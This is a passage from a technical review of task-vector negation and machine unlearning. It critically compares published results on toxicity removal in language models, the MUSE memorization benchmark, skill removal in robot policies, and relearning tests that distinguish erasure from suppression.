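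### Separating toxicity from what the vector shares with others

Choosing the right starting model keeps one known skill out of the vector. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) try to remove everything a toxic vector shares with other task vectors, without having to name the skills involved.

The method works on one weight matrix at a time. A change to the matrix can move the layer's output only in certain directions, which together form the change's column space. Suppose the toxic change can move the output along the x and y axes, and a change from fine-tuning on physics can move it along x and z. Projecting a vector onto one of these planes and then onto the other keeps its x component and reduces y and z to zero. The x direction is therefore shared, and y is unique to the toxic change. If part of the toxic change is (3, 2,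 0), its shared component is (3, 0, 0) and its unique component is (0, 2, 0).

Real directions rarely match exactly, so Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if the double projection keeps at least 85% of it. For two task vectors, this means their directions are less than about 23° apart. The split is useful only when each change covers a limited set of directions. A square matrix of full rank can move the output in any direction, so everything would count as shared.

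Damirchi and colleagues made toxic vectors for LLaMA-2-7B from two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and compared them with seven other fine-tuned versions of the model, including ones trained on physics and on general instructions. The control tasks were grade-school math, hard reasoning problems, exam questions, and question answering in several languages. Lower toxicity is better in the table. The last row has two control averages because the two toxic vectors were tested separately.

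| Model | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Control average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique component subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 / 34.7 |

Subtracting only the unique component gives better results on both toxicity and the controls than subtracting the whole vector, so a different choice of α alone can't explain the gap. This is probably because the shared component contains changes useful for many kinds of text, and subtracting the whole vector reverses those too. Subtracting the whole vector did most of its damage to reasoning, where the score fell from 39.0 to 30.1. Subtracting only the unique component left the score at 37.8 or 36.3.

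The number of other vectors also matters. When Damirchi and colleagues used only two vectors to find the shared component, control performance fell fastest as they increased the subtraction, and it fell more slowly with a larger pool. This fits their explanation, since a larger pool should capture more of the changes that toxicity shares with other skills.

Their description of the comparison slightly favors the new method. They say whole task vectors fail to reduce toxicity effectively, which is true on ToxiGen but not on RealToxicityPrompts, where toxicity fell by two-thirds. The "47%" reduction in their summary is 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original toxicity. Model Surgery, an earlier method that changes only selected parts of the weight matrices, gives a similar trade-off, with toxicity of 39.9 and 5.2 and a control average of 34.9.

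### Memorized documents

Removing a document is a more exact goal than reducing toxicity, because one can compare the edited model with a model that was never trained on the document. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built the *MUSE* benchmark around this comparison. In the News part, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on BBC articles published after the model's release and then tried to remove some of those articles. In the Books part, they fine-tuned ICLM-7B, which had not been trained on the Harry Potter novels, on those novels and on fan-written encyclopedia pages about them. They then tried to remove the novels while keeping what the model had learned from the pages.

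The benchmark's main measures are:

- **Verbatim memory:** the model receives the start of a passage, and the score is the overlap between its continuation and the real one.
- **Factual recall:** the model answers questions about the documents, and the score is the overlap with the correct answers.
- **Privacy leakage:** a tester tries to tell from the model's predictions whether it trained on the documents.
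- **Utility:** this is factual recall on the material that the model should keep.

The leakage score compares the tester's success with the edited model to their success with the retrained one:

leakage = (AUC of edited model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

AUC measures how well the test separates documents the model trained on from documents it didn't. A value near 0.5 means that the test does no better than chance, while values near 0 or 1 reveal which documents were used in training. The ideal leakage score is therefore zero. A large negative score means that the documents are still familiar to the model, and a large positive score means that they are even less familiar than unseen documents would be.

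| Model | Verbatim memory | Factual recall | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| News: retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| News: task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| News: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| Books: original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Books: retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0% | 74.5 |
| Books: task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5% | 64.7 |
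| Books: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0% | 0.0 |

Subtraction caused essentially no forgetting. The only visible improvement was a seven-point drop in factual recall on Books, and the two scores' confidence intervals overlap. Lee and colleagues call task vectors "especially effective" in their introduction and say the method sharply reduces utility, but their results contradict both claims.

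Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) later followed the benchmark's procedure in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* and got much the same result. They concluded that the task vector "fails completely in unlearning" on both datasets. Verbatim memory on Books fell from 99.7 to 98.9. On News it rose from 56.3 to 66.7, while utility fell from 54.6 to 50.3.

### Is the text too well learned to subtract?

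Ilharco and colleagues warned that a behavior is harder to subtract when the model already shows it strongly. The benchmark seems designed to create this problem. Lee and colleagues took the model that had already memorized the documents, trained it for ten more passes on the same documents until it overfitted, and used the difference between the models before and after this extra training as the task vector.

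Subtracting a task vector might not stop a model from reciting a memorized sentence. Suppose the model gives the sentence's next word a probability of 0.99. The logarithm of the odds (99 to 1) is about 4.6. If further training raises the probability to 0.999, the log-odds rise to about 6.9, so the vector adds only 2.3. In a linearized model, subtracting it once would lower the log-odds from 4.6 to 2.3, which is still a probability of 0.91, so the model would go on reciting the sentence.

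This explanation fits Books well, because the original model already scored 99.8 on verbatim memory and further training could add almost nothing. It fits News less well, because the original model scored 58.4 and still had plenty to learn in ten more passes. A direct test would need the overfitted model's scores, which the benchmark's results don't include.

The scaling coefficient is another reason to doubt the benchmark. The formula in the paper subtracts the vector once, but the appendix gives α = 2⁹, or 512, for both datasets. Subtracting an ordinary task vector 512 times would wreck a model, so either these vectors were almost zero or the coefficient doesn't mean what it appears to. In either case, the benchmark is weak evidence of how well a well-tuned subtraction could work.

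### Taking the vector from an earlier model

If the problem is that the model has already learned the text, one remedy is to make the vector from a copy that hasn't. In the example above, suppose fine-tuning such a copy raises the next word's probability from 0.01 to 0.99. The log-odds rise from −4.6 to 4.6, so the vector adds 9.2 to them. If it has the same effect in the model that memorized the text, subtracting it once returns the probability to 0.01. Here subtraction is meant to undo earlier training, whereas with GPT-2 it pushed the model past its starting point.

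*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The researchers fine-tuned a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the documents and subtracted the resulting vector from the final model. They also added a second vector, trained on material to be kept. The table gives their results on Books, with memory and utility on the same 0-to-100 scale as before.

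| Model | Verbatim memory | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49 | −100.0 | 62 |
| Trained without the documents | 17 | 0.0 | 67 |
| Vector from the final model | 13 | −84.3 | 48 |
| Vector from the earlier checkpoint | 16 | 14.7 | 65 |

The earlier checkpoint gives a model much closer to one that never read the documents. Some of the better utility probably comes from the added vector, so the starting point doesn't explain the whole difference. The ordinary vector also stopped most of the recitation this time, though it greatly reduced utility, so its complete failure on MUSE was not inevitable. The strength of the memory can't fully explain that failure either, since this model's verbatim score of 49 was not far below the 58.4 on News.

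The difference was greater on RESTOR, a benchmark that tests whether unlearning restores a model's factual knowledge after training on false statements about real people and things. This training lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 64.8% to 44.3%. Subtracting an ordinary task vector raised it only to 44.5%, while the method with an earlier checkpoint raised it to 64.0%.

The checkpoint doesn't have to be the last one before the model trained on the documents. Using one from about 3.5 trillion training tokens earlier still reduced verbatim memory on Books to 12, but utility fell to 51. A direction found early in training evidently still works much later, though less precisely.

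Low scores on these tests don't prove erasure. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a different unlearning method cut verbatim memory on News to 2.5, but fine-tuning on an unrelated task then brought it back up to 57.3.

Starting from the right model also doesn't guarantee that other knowledge is safe. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove 1% of them by subtracting a vector made from the original pre-trained model. Of the 30 weights that the subtraction would change most, most moved in the direction that raises the loss on the authors to be kept. Thirty weights are a tiny sample, but it is plausible that the kept and removed authors share weights, because the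 model learned the same kinds of questions about all of them.

A smaller α would reduce this damage, but it would reduce the forgetting too. Cai and colleagues instead give each weight its own multiplier,

w = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

where g_f is the gradient of the loss on the data to forget and g_r is the gradient on the data to retain. A weight with gradients of 3 and 1 gets 75% of the subtraction, and one with gradients of 1 and 3 gets 25%. A second version squares the gradients first, which changes these shares to 90% and 10%. They report that the method consistently improves on plain subtraction, both on the invented authors and on MUSE. It does require some of the data to be kept, which plain subtraction doesn't.

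Both remedies require a copy of the model from before it learned the material. Such a copy is easy to keep when the benchmark includes training the model on the documents. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) also tests the removal of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge that a model acquired in its general training. This knowledge may come from many documents spread throughout pre-training, so there may be no checkpoint that both lacks it and is close enough to the final model to give a precise vector.

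## Robot policies: measuring every other skill after a subtraction

Tests on image classifiers and language models usually include only one or two control tasks. With a robot policy that has a fixed list of skills, researchers can remove each skill in turn and test all the others. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues did this with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Subtraction usually removed the target skill, but it often seriously damaged other skills.

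### Ten skills, one subtraction at a time

The main experiment uses a policy that Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built for *MergeVLA*. The policy had learned ten skills from the Goal suite of *LIBERO* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. All ten have the same objects in the same places and differ only in what the robot has to do with them.

Wang and colleagues made each skill's vector from the base model and subtracted it from this policy, which already performed every skill almost perfectly. The subtraction is meant to undo something the model has already learned, as with the vectors made from earlier language-model checkpoints.

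After each subtraction, the robot attempted all ten skills, 20 times each. The table shows the results at α = 1. Retention is a control skill's success rate after the subtraction divided by its rate before.

| Skill to remove | Its success before | Its success after | Average retention, other nine skills | Lowest retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open middle drawer | 95% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 100% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
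| Bowl in top drawer | 95% | 5% | 51% | 0% |
| Push plate to stove | 100% | 0% | 65% | 5% |
| Cream cheese in bowl | 100% | 15% | 64% | 5% |
| Bowl on stove | 100% | 100% | 44% | 5% |
| Bowl on cabinet | 100% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Turn on stove | 100% | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| Bowl on plate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine bottle on rack | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five edits suppressed the target and partly preserved the controls, with an average retention of 57.8%. Three failed to suppress the target, and the other two left the robot unable to do anything.

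The results are oddest for the three skills that resisted subtraction. After Wang and colleagues subtracted the vector for putting the bowl on the stove, the robot still did this every time, but its success rate on the other skills, the controls, fell by more than half. Average retention of the controls was 30% across the three resistant cases, about half the average for the five suppressed ones, which contradicts the paper's description of the controls as staying high. A larger α doesn't solve the problem, because by α = 1.5 the policy fails at every skill.

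### New starting positions

For the five suppressible skills, Wang and colleagues then chose the smallest α at which the robot never succeeded at the target. They tested these edits from 20 starting positions that they hadn't used to choose α.

| Skill to remove | α | Target successes | Average retention | Lowest success on a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
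| Wine bottle on cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Bowl in top drawer | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| Push plate to stove | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Cream cheese in bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

Success on all five targets stayed at 0%, although 20 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The edited policy also failed on three paraphrases of "open the middle drawer", all of which the original policy could follow. Average retention across the five edits was 52%.

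The cream cheese result shows that removing a skill completely can severely damage others. At α = 1, the robot still succeeded at the target task 15% of the time and retained 64% of its success on other skills. Raising α to 1.25 eliminated the remaining successes on the target task, but retention fell to 4%. The starting positions also differed, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

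An average also doesn't show which skills were lost. Retention averages 67% if all nine controls lose a third of their success, but also if six are unaffected and three fail completely. The edits for the wine bottle and the plate both averaged 65% retention, and each left at least one control skill at zero. Even the best edit, for the middle drawer, did uneven damage. Five controls worked about as well as before, but success at putting the bowl in the top drawer fell from 17 of 20 attempts to 7, and success at putting the wine bottle on the rack fell from 19 to 8.

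### A random vector and the opposite sign

Wang and colleagues also moved the weights along a random vector of the same size, again at α = 1, and tested four skills.

| Edit | Middle drawer (target) | Bowl on stove | Wine bottle on cabinet | Bowl in top drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Subtract the drawer vector | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Random vector | 75% | 95% | 85% | 40% |

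The random vector lowered success on the target by only 25 points, so the direction of the task vector matters. But the task vector also damaged two of the controls much more than the random vector did, which isn't what one would expect of a local edit. At α = 0.75 the drawer edit did better, leaving success at 0% on the target and an average of 75% on the three controls.

When Wang and colleagues added the drawer vector to the policy, success at opening the drawer fell to 50%. Part of the harm therefore comes from moving the weights along this line in either direction, since an effect that simply reversed with the sign would have kept or improved the skill. The sign still matters, because subtracting the vector reduced success to 0%.

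This experiment makes subtraction look more selective than it is. Its only control skill was putting the bowl on the stove, and success on that skill stayed at 100% after subtraction. But that skill is unusually robust. When all nine control skills were measured after the same subtraction, average success was only 43.9%.

### Gradient methods with and without retained data

Wang and colleagues compared subtracting the middle-drawer skill with three gradient methods and with a policy retrained without that skill. Gradient ascent uses only demonstrations of the target skill. NegGrad+ and Gradient-Difference also train on demonstrations of the skills to keep.

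| Method | Target successes | Average success on controls | Lowest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20 of 20 | 93.3% | 85% |
| Negation | 0 of 20 | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0 of 20 | 0.0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0 of 20 | 66.1% | 0% |
| Gradient-Difference | 0 of 20 | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retrained without the skill | 0 of 20 | 95.6% | 85% |

The retrained policy never opens the drawer, so a success rate of zero is the right goal for this skill. Gradient-Difference comes closest to retraining, but it needs data and further training when the skill is removed. Negation needs neither once the task vector exists, but creating each vector requires fine-tuning a model on that skill.

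The comparison favors negation because it uses the skill that negation removed most cleanly. Wang and colleagues didn't run the gradient methods on the cream cheese skill, for example, where negation destroyed nearly every other skill.

Plain gradient ascent also worked badly in other experiments on robot policies. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to stop robots from carrying on as if they had grasped an object they had missed. Gradient ascent lowered task success from 26% to 0% on one policy and from 41.9% to 4.8% on another, and the unwanted behavior became more common on both. A method that weakens internal features linked to the mistake and strengthens those linked to success raised task success to 58% and 54.3%, respectively, and also helped on a real robot arm.

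Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) likewise found in *VLA-Forget* that gradient ascent makes the model forget the target but leaves task success at only 40%. Their method, which also trains on data the model should retain and edits selected layers, reached 78% task success with the same forgetting score.

### Removing several skills

Selectivity disappeared when Wang and colleagues subtracted more than one vector. They set α to 1/√k for k skills, which keeps the total change about as long as a single task vector if the vectors are at right angles. With two skills, the drawer and the wine bottle on the cabinet, success fell to 0% on both targets and to an average of 10% on the controls. With three or more, the robot failed at everything.

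Each of the two subtractions does much less damage alone. At similar α, three controls averaged between 75% and 88%. If the vectors were disentangled, subtracting both would leave other skills intact too. But the collapse doesn't require a complicated interaction between the vectors, since two small changes to the robot's movements could each be tolerable and still cause failure when added together.

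Wang and colleagues also made the two vectors exactly orthogonal, either to each other or to the directions of the skills to keep. The policy still collapsed when they subtracted the vectors at full strength. At half strength, the one control they tested stayed at 100%, but the robot still performed the target skills 15–40% of the time.

### Other suites and other policies

Subtraction can most easily look selective in the Goal suite, because its skills involve different movements. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's location varies. In the Object suite, the robot always picks up an object and puts it down, but the object changes. The Long suite has longer tasks with several steps. In the next table, an edit counts as selective if target success is at most 20% and average control success is at least 40%.

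| Policy and suite | Selective edits | Average success on other skills |
|---|---|---|
| MergeVLA, Goal | 5 of 10 | 37.7% |
| MergeVLA, Spatial | 0 of 4 | 61.7% |
| MergeVLA, Object | 0 of 4 | 5.8% |
| MergeVLA, Long | 0 of 4 | 11.7% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 3 of 3 | 50.8% |
| π0.5, Goal | 3 of 4 | 54.6% |
| π0.5, Long | 0 of 4 | 3.3% |

The high average on Spatial is misleading. Two of its four edits barely changed any skill, including the target, and the only edit that fully suppressed its target also reduced every other skill to 0%. On Object, two edits stopped the robot from doing anything. Another left its target at 85% while the other three skills fell to 10–15%.

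Shared movements are a plausible explanation, consistent with Li and colleagues' theoretical result that similar tasks are harder to separate. But Wang and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why two of the edits on the Spatial tasks were harmless, since those tasks also share a movement.

OpenVLA and π0.5 are larger policies that produce movements in different ways. Wang and colleagues say OpenVLA's controls are less protected than those of the main policy, but OpenVLA was much weaker before editing. Across the three edits with a testable target, average success on its controls was 54% before and 57% after. This is the cleanest result in the audit, although it rests on only ten attempts per skill. One of the edits still lowered success at opening the drawer from 70% to 30%.

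The outcome for a given skill also depends on the policy. Turning on the stove and putting the bowl on the stove resisted subtraction in MergeVLA, but both fell to 0% success in π0.5. Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the plate destroyed every skill in MergeVLA, while π0.5 kept 68.3% success on the three other skills tested.

The effect of subtraction also depends on the fine-tuning run. Wang and colleagues trained the drawer vector three times with the same settings, and subtracting each version at α = 1 left drawer success at 0%, 70% and 5%. The main table uses only one training run per skill, and all the experiments were in simulation.

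### Near-orthogonal vectors and overlapping effects

The theory requires a task vector to be orthogonal to the output gradients on other tasks' inputs. The cosine similarity between different tasks' vectors is easier to measure, and it is zero when the vectors are orthogonal. Wang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.013 to 0.014 in all four MergeVLA suites, yet average success on other skills after a subtraction ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. Nearly orthogonal task vectors therefore don't guarantee that an edit is local.

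Within the Goal suite, similarity didn't predict which skills an edit would damage either. But the similarities in that suite were all between 0.003 and 0.018, which is too little variation to test the relationship well. Larger similarities may still be harmful. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which artificially increasing the similarity between task vectors made a merged model collapse.

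Orthogonal task vectors can have overlapping effects because the effect of a weight change also depends on the inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. The task vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if the second input is always zero, they change the output by the same amount. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) makes this point mathematically. The relevant measure of overlap scales each direction by how much the inputs vary along it, and it matches ordinary orthogonality only if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

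*No Task Left Behind* (Marczak, Magistri and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear relationship between the cosine similarity of task vectors and the benefit of adding them together in image classifiers. In language models, *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026) found that a coding vector interfered with a safety vector about six percentage points more than with a math vector on coding prompts, but found no difference on math prompts. The angle between two vectors is a single number, so it can't capture a difference that depends on the prompts.

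Adding task vectors can damage skills even when the tasks mostly rely on different weights. Fu and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the weights in their merged policies mattered to only one task by their measure. Yet when they added the vectors of four OpenVLA models, success fell to 0% on every suite, from an average of 76.5% for the separate models. A skill can depend on weights that its own fine-tuning barely changed, so another task's vector can damage it by changing those weights.

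Wang and colleagues also measured locality more directly. They subtracted a small part of each Goal vector, then divided how far the policy's internal activations moved on the target skill's inputs by the average movement on other skills' inputs. A local vector would give a very large ratio, but the ten ratios ranged from 0.86 to 1.21. This isn't a strict test of weight disentanglement, because it measures activations rather than outputs. Still, it suggests that these vectors affect the policy about equally across skills, and that the target often fails first for some other reason.

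Robots are also a stricter test than image classifiers. If an edit caused a fatal mistake in 1% of steps, and these mistakes were independent, a robot would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, because a small one can put the robot in a situation unlike any in its training demonstrations (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026).

An edit that causes a larger error on individual predictions can even leave the robot more successful at a task. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues subtracted the drawer vector and, separately, added both it and the vector for putting the bowl on the stove. The subtraction increased the prediction error on demonstrations by 0.09, and the addition increased it by 0.05. Yet the robot could still put the wine bottle on the cabinet 90% of the time after the subtraction, and never after the addition.

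## Recovery tests: whether the knowledge is erased or suppressed

After Wang and colleagues subtracted the vector for opening the middle drawer, the robot failed at that skill in every trial. It would have failed whether the edit erased the skill or only suppressed it. A relearning test can help distinguish erasure from suppression.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If the skill was erased, the edited model should need about as much training to regain it as a similar model needs to learn it for the first time, and much less if the skill was only suppressed.

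Fast recovery means little without a baseline, because a capable model may pick up a simple skill in a few steps whether or not it had the skill before. For this reason, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) criticizes tests that report relearning time alone. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline by giving the same training to a model that never saw the forgotten material. Many of the unlearned models regained the material faster than that model learned it. The benchmark's nine unlearning methods don't include negation.

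Deeb and Roger also give an exact definition of erasure. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Now imagine a world where the right answer was 1949, and a model trained there in the same way. If an unlearning method really erases the date, then applying it to both models should leave no difference that depends on which date was true. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

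I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the edited weights reduces uncertainty about the answer. This is a strict standard, since it counts information that nobody yet knows how to extract. A recovery test can therefore prove that erasure failed, but it can't prove that erasure succeeded.

### Adding the vector back

Negation shifts the weights once, and adding the same amount back undoes it:

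(θ0 − ατ) + ατ = θ0

Anyone with the vector and the value of α can restore the original model without any training, apart from tiny rounding errors.

Recovering a skill by adding the task vector back doesn't show that the edited model still contained it. Suppose someone replaces every weight in a network with a random number and saves the differences between the old and new weights. Adding those differences back restores the network perfectly, even though the random weights contain none of its abilities, because the saved differences supply everything that was lost.

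A task vector carries information about its task, since adding it to the pre-trained model produces a better classifier. Being able to reverse the subtraction therefore shows only that the edited weights and the vector together contain the skill. Someone with only the edited weights would have to recover the skill by training, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how long that would take.

The linearized model gives some reason to expect that someone with the training data for the removed behavior could restore it with little fine-tuning. In that model, subtraction leaves the training examples' gradients unchanged, so fine-tuning the edited model on the same examples can rebuild the change that the subtraction reversed. Real networks aren't linear, so this needs an experiment.

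### Retraining the robot on the lost skill

Wang and colleagues ran that experiment for one robot skill. They fine-tuned three models to open the middle drawer: the negated policy, the base model they had used to make the task vectors, and the unedited policy. The table shows how often each succeeded in 20 trials from the same starting positions.

| Model | Before | 250 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
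|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, never had the skill | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Negated policy | 0% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Unedited policy | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |

After 250 steps, the negated policy succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the base model in none. The 95% confidence intervals are 64–95% and 0–16%, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues call the result consistent with "behavioral masking", which this report calls suppression, but they don't claim to have ruled out every form of forgetting. "Suppression Sticks" in their title refers to the robot's continued failure from new starting positions, but the suppression doesn't survive further training.

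However, the base model closed the gap by 500 steps, when it succeeded every time. The negated policy recovered sometime in the first 250 steps and the base model learned the skill sometime in the next 250, so the difference in speed could be large or quite small. Testing every 25 steps would have shown how large it was.

The base model is also a poor match for the negated policy. It hadn't learned any of the other nine skills, while the negated policy still had many of them and could already move the arm around this scene. One of those skills begins with opening the top drawer of the same cabinet. The negated policy may have recovered quickly because it retained knowledge of opening the middle drawer, because its knowledge of opening the top one transferred, or both.

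Wang and colleagues' relearning test left out a better baseline, the policy they retrained without the drawer skill for their comparison with gradient methods. If this policy also learned the drawer skill within 250 steps, the negated policy's fast recovery would be no evidence of suppression. The case for suppression would be far stronger than it is now if the retrained policy took much longer.

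The test also covers only one skill and one training seed. The results of subtracting the drawer vector varied widely between training runs, so recovery might vary just as much. The exact figure of 85% is therefore unreliable, but the direction of the result is what we would expect if the knowledge were suppressed.

### Accuracy below chance

The published CLIP figures support a second argument for suppression, though this is an inference that Ilharco and colleagues don't make. Negation lowered ViT-L/14's accuracy on MNIST from 76.4% to 2.69%, which is too low for a model that can no longer tell digits apart, since guessing among ten digits would score about 10%.

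Suppose a model guesses without using any information about the digit in the picture. It answers "0" with probability q₀, "1" with probability q₁ and so on. If p₀, p₁ and so on are the shares of each digit in the test set, its expected accuracy is

q₀p₀ + q₁p₁ + … + q₉p₉

The expected accuracy of a guesser that ignores the image is a weighted average of each digit's share of the test images, so it can't be lower than the smallest share. The rarest digit in MNIST is 5, at about 9% of the images, so the worst such guesser always answers "5" and gets roughly 890 of the 10,000 test images right. The negated model gets about 270 right. Chance can't plausibly produce a gap that large, so the model's answers must depend on which digit the image shows.

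Sign reversal predicts this. A student who gets nearly every question wrong on a true-or-false test must know most of the answers. Similarly, the edited network must still respond differently to pictures of a 3 and pictures of a 7 in order to lower the score of "3" on the first and the score of "7" on the second.

With ten options, though, a wrong answer reveals much less than it does with two. If the negated model's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each answer would provide about 0.06 bits of information about the digit, out of the 3.3 bits needed to identify it. The same calculation gives about 1.8 bits for the model before the edit. These are minimum values, and the true ones could be much higher, because a model that called every 3 an 8 and every 8 a 3 would score zero on both digits while separating them perfectly.

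The accuracy figure shows that some information about the digits survives, but not that most of it does. The full set of scores would be more informative, because if sign reversal is the right explanation, the correct digit should often have the lowest of the ten.

The argument doesn't extend to the other tasks. Negation also leaves accuracy below 10% on EuroSAT and SVHN, which have ten classes each, but their classes are less equal in size, so a model that ignored the images could score about as low. Gradient ascent on MNIST gives a more extreme case, leaving ViT-B/16 with 0.04% accuracy on the digits and 1.20% on ImageNet. The model had become useless as a general classifier but still separated digits well enough to avoid the right answer almost every time.

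### What other unlearning methods leave behind

Studies of unlearning methods other than negation also mostly point toward suppression. Deeb and Roger tested three such methods on the language model Llama 3 8B. One combines gradient ascent on the target facts with ordinary training on other text, another (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activations on the target text, and the third trains the model on wrong answers.

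In ordinary relearning, training on the forgotten facts teaches them again. Their test avoids this by dividing the facts into two groups, retraining the unlearned model on one group and testing it on the other. The facts are nearly independent, so learning the dates of some historical events shouldn't reveal the dates of others. If accuracy on the untrained group goes up, the model must have retained those facts after unlearning.

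For facts learned in pre-training, including dates, exam questions and hazardous knowledge, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Most of the knowledge evidently came back, though 88% somewhat overstates the share because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers.

Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model in which they knew the facts were suppressed. They trained invented birth dates into the first half of the network's layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the dates was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining on other dates, so the test can detect suppression.

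*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared single and repeated unlearning using six methods, again not including negation. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on the language model Yi-6B, as percent accuracy at predicting text. The retraining used the forgotten text.

| Model | Text to forget | Text to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.9 | 65.5 |
| After one removal | 60.3 | 50.9 |
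| After one removal, then retraining | 76.9 | 65.5 |
| After 100 removals with larger steps | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After 100 removals, then retraining | 2.1 | 1.8 |

One removal was almost completely reversible. A hundred removals with larger steps did lasting damage, but they destroyed the model's ability to predict any text, including the text it was supposed to keep. Xu and colleagues use "irreversible forgetting" only for permanent losses confined to the target, so this collapse doesn't qualify.

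The single-removal result has the weakness that Deeb and Roger identified. Some of the recovery could be new learning, and there is no model that never saw the text to compare against. Better evidence comes from milder runs of repeated unlearning. In those runs, retraining on text the model was meant to keep, or on unrelated text, restored its internal representations about as well as retraining on the forgotten text did.

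The cleanest comparison uses small image classifiers, which take little compute to retrain from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual ones because a model can recognize a typical airplane without having trained on that picture. They didn't test negation either.

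A model retrained without the 500 pictures recognized about half of them. Several unlearning methods reached a similar figure, so by that measure they had succeeded. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models only on the remaining training images. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, while several of the unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. Neither new learning nor a badly matched baseline can explain this recovery, so those models' weights still held the influence of the 500 pictures.

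### What this predicts for a straight-line edit

Siddiqui and colleagues found that knowledge was easier to recover when the edited weights were close to the original weights, measured by the length of the difference between them. It was also easier to recover when the two sets of weights were linearly connected, which means that models along the straight line between them also work well. Accuracy collapsed partway along the line from the original model to the retrained one, so those two were not linearly connected. Distance predicted recovery more reliably than linear connectivity did.

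Negation should probably be easy to reverse. The negated model's distance from the original is α times the length of the task vector, and fine-tuning usually moves a model much less than training from scratch does. The points on the line between the two models are negations with smaller values of α. In the CLIP experiments, ImageNet accuracy declines gradually as α grows, with no collapse in the middle.

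One can draw a straight line between any two models with the same architecture, so what matters is how the models along it perform. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, likewise infer from linear connectivity that most approximate unlearning methods work differently from retraining. They also find that models within the same low-loss region can differ substantially on privacy measures, so connectivity is a rough guide at best.

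A larger α would increase the distance, but probably not usefully, since the robot policy failed at every skill by α = 1.5. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which the methods that best resisted recovery also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

How far unlearning moves the weights may matter less in language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested several unlearning methods, though not negation, and measured how much forgotten material returned after retraining. On one model, a pruning method moved the weights more than 100 times as far as a gradient method did, yet more of the material came back after pruning. Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between distance and the amount recovered was only −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery.

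They propose a score that is high when an edit mostly changes weights that matter more for the material to forget than for the material to keep. The score's correlation with recovery was −0.78, and still −0.74 without the method they had designed around the same idea. An edit that makes small changes to nearly all the weights scores close to zero. An ordinary task vector is that kind of edit, so the score probably also predicts easy recovery for negation, although nobody in these studies calculated it.

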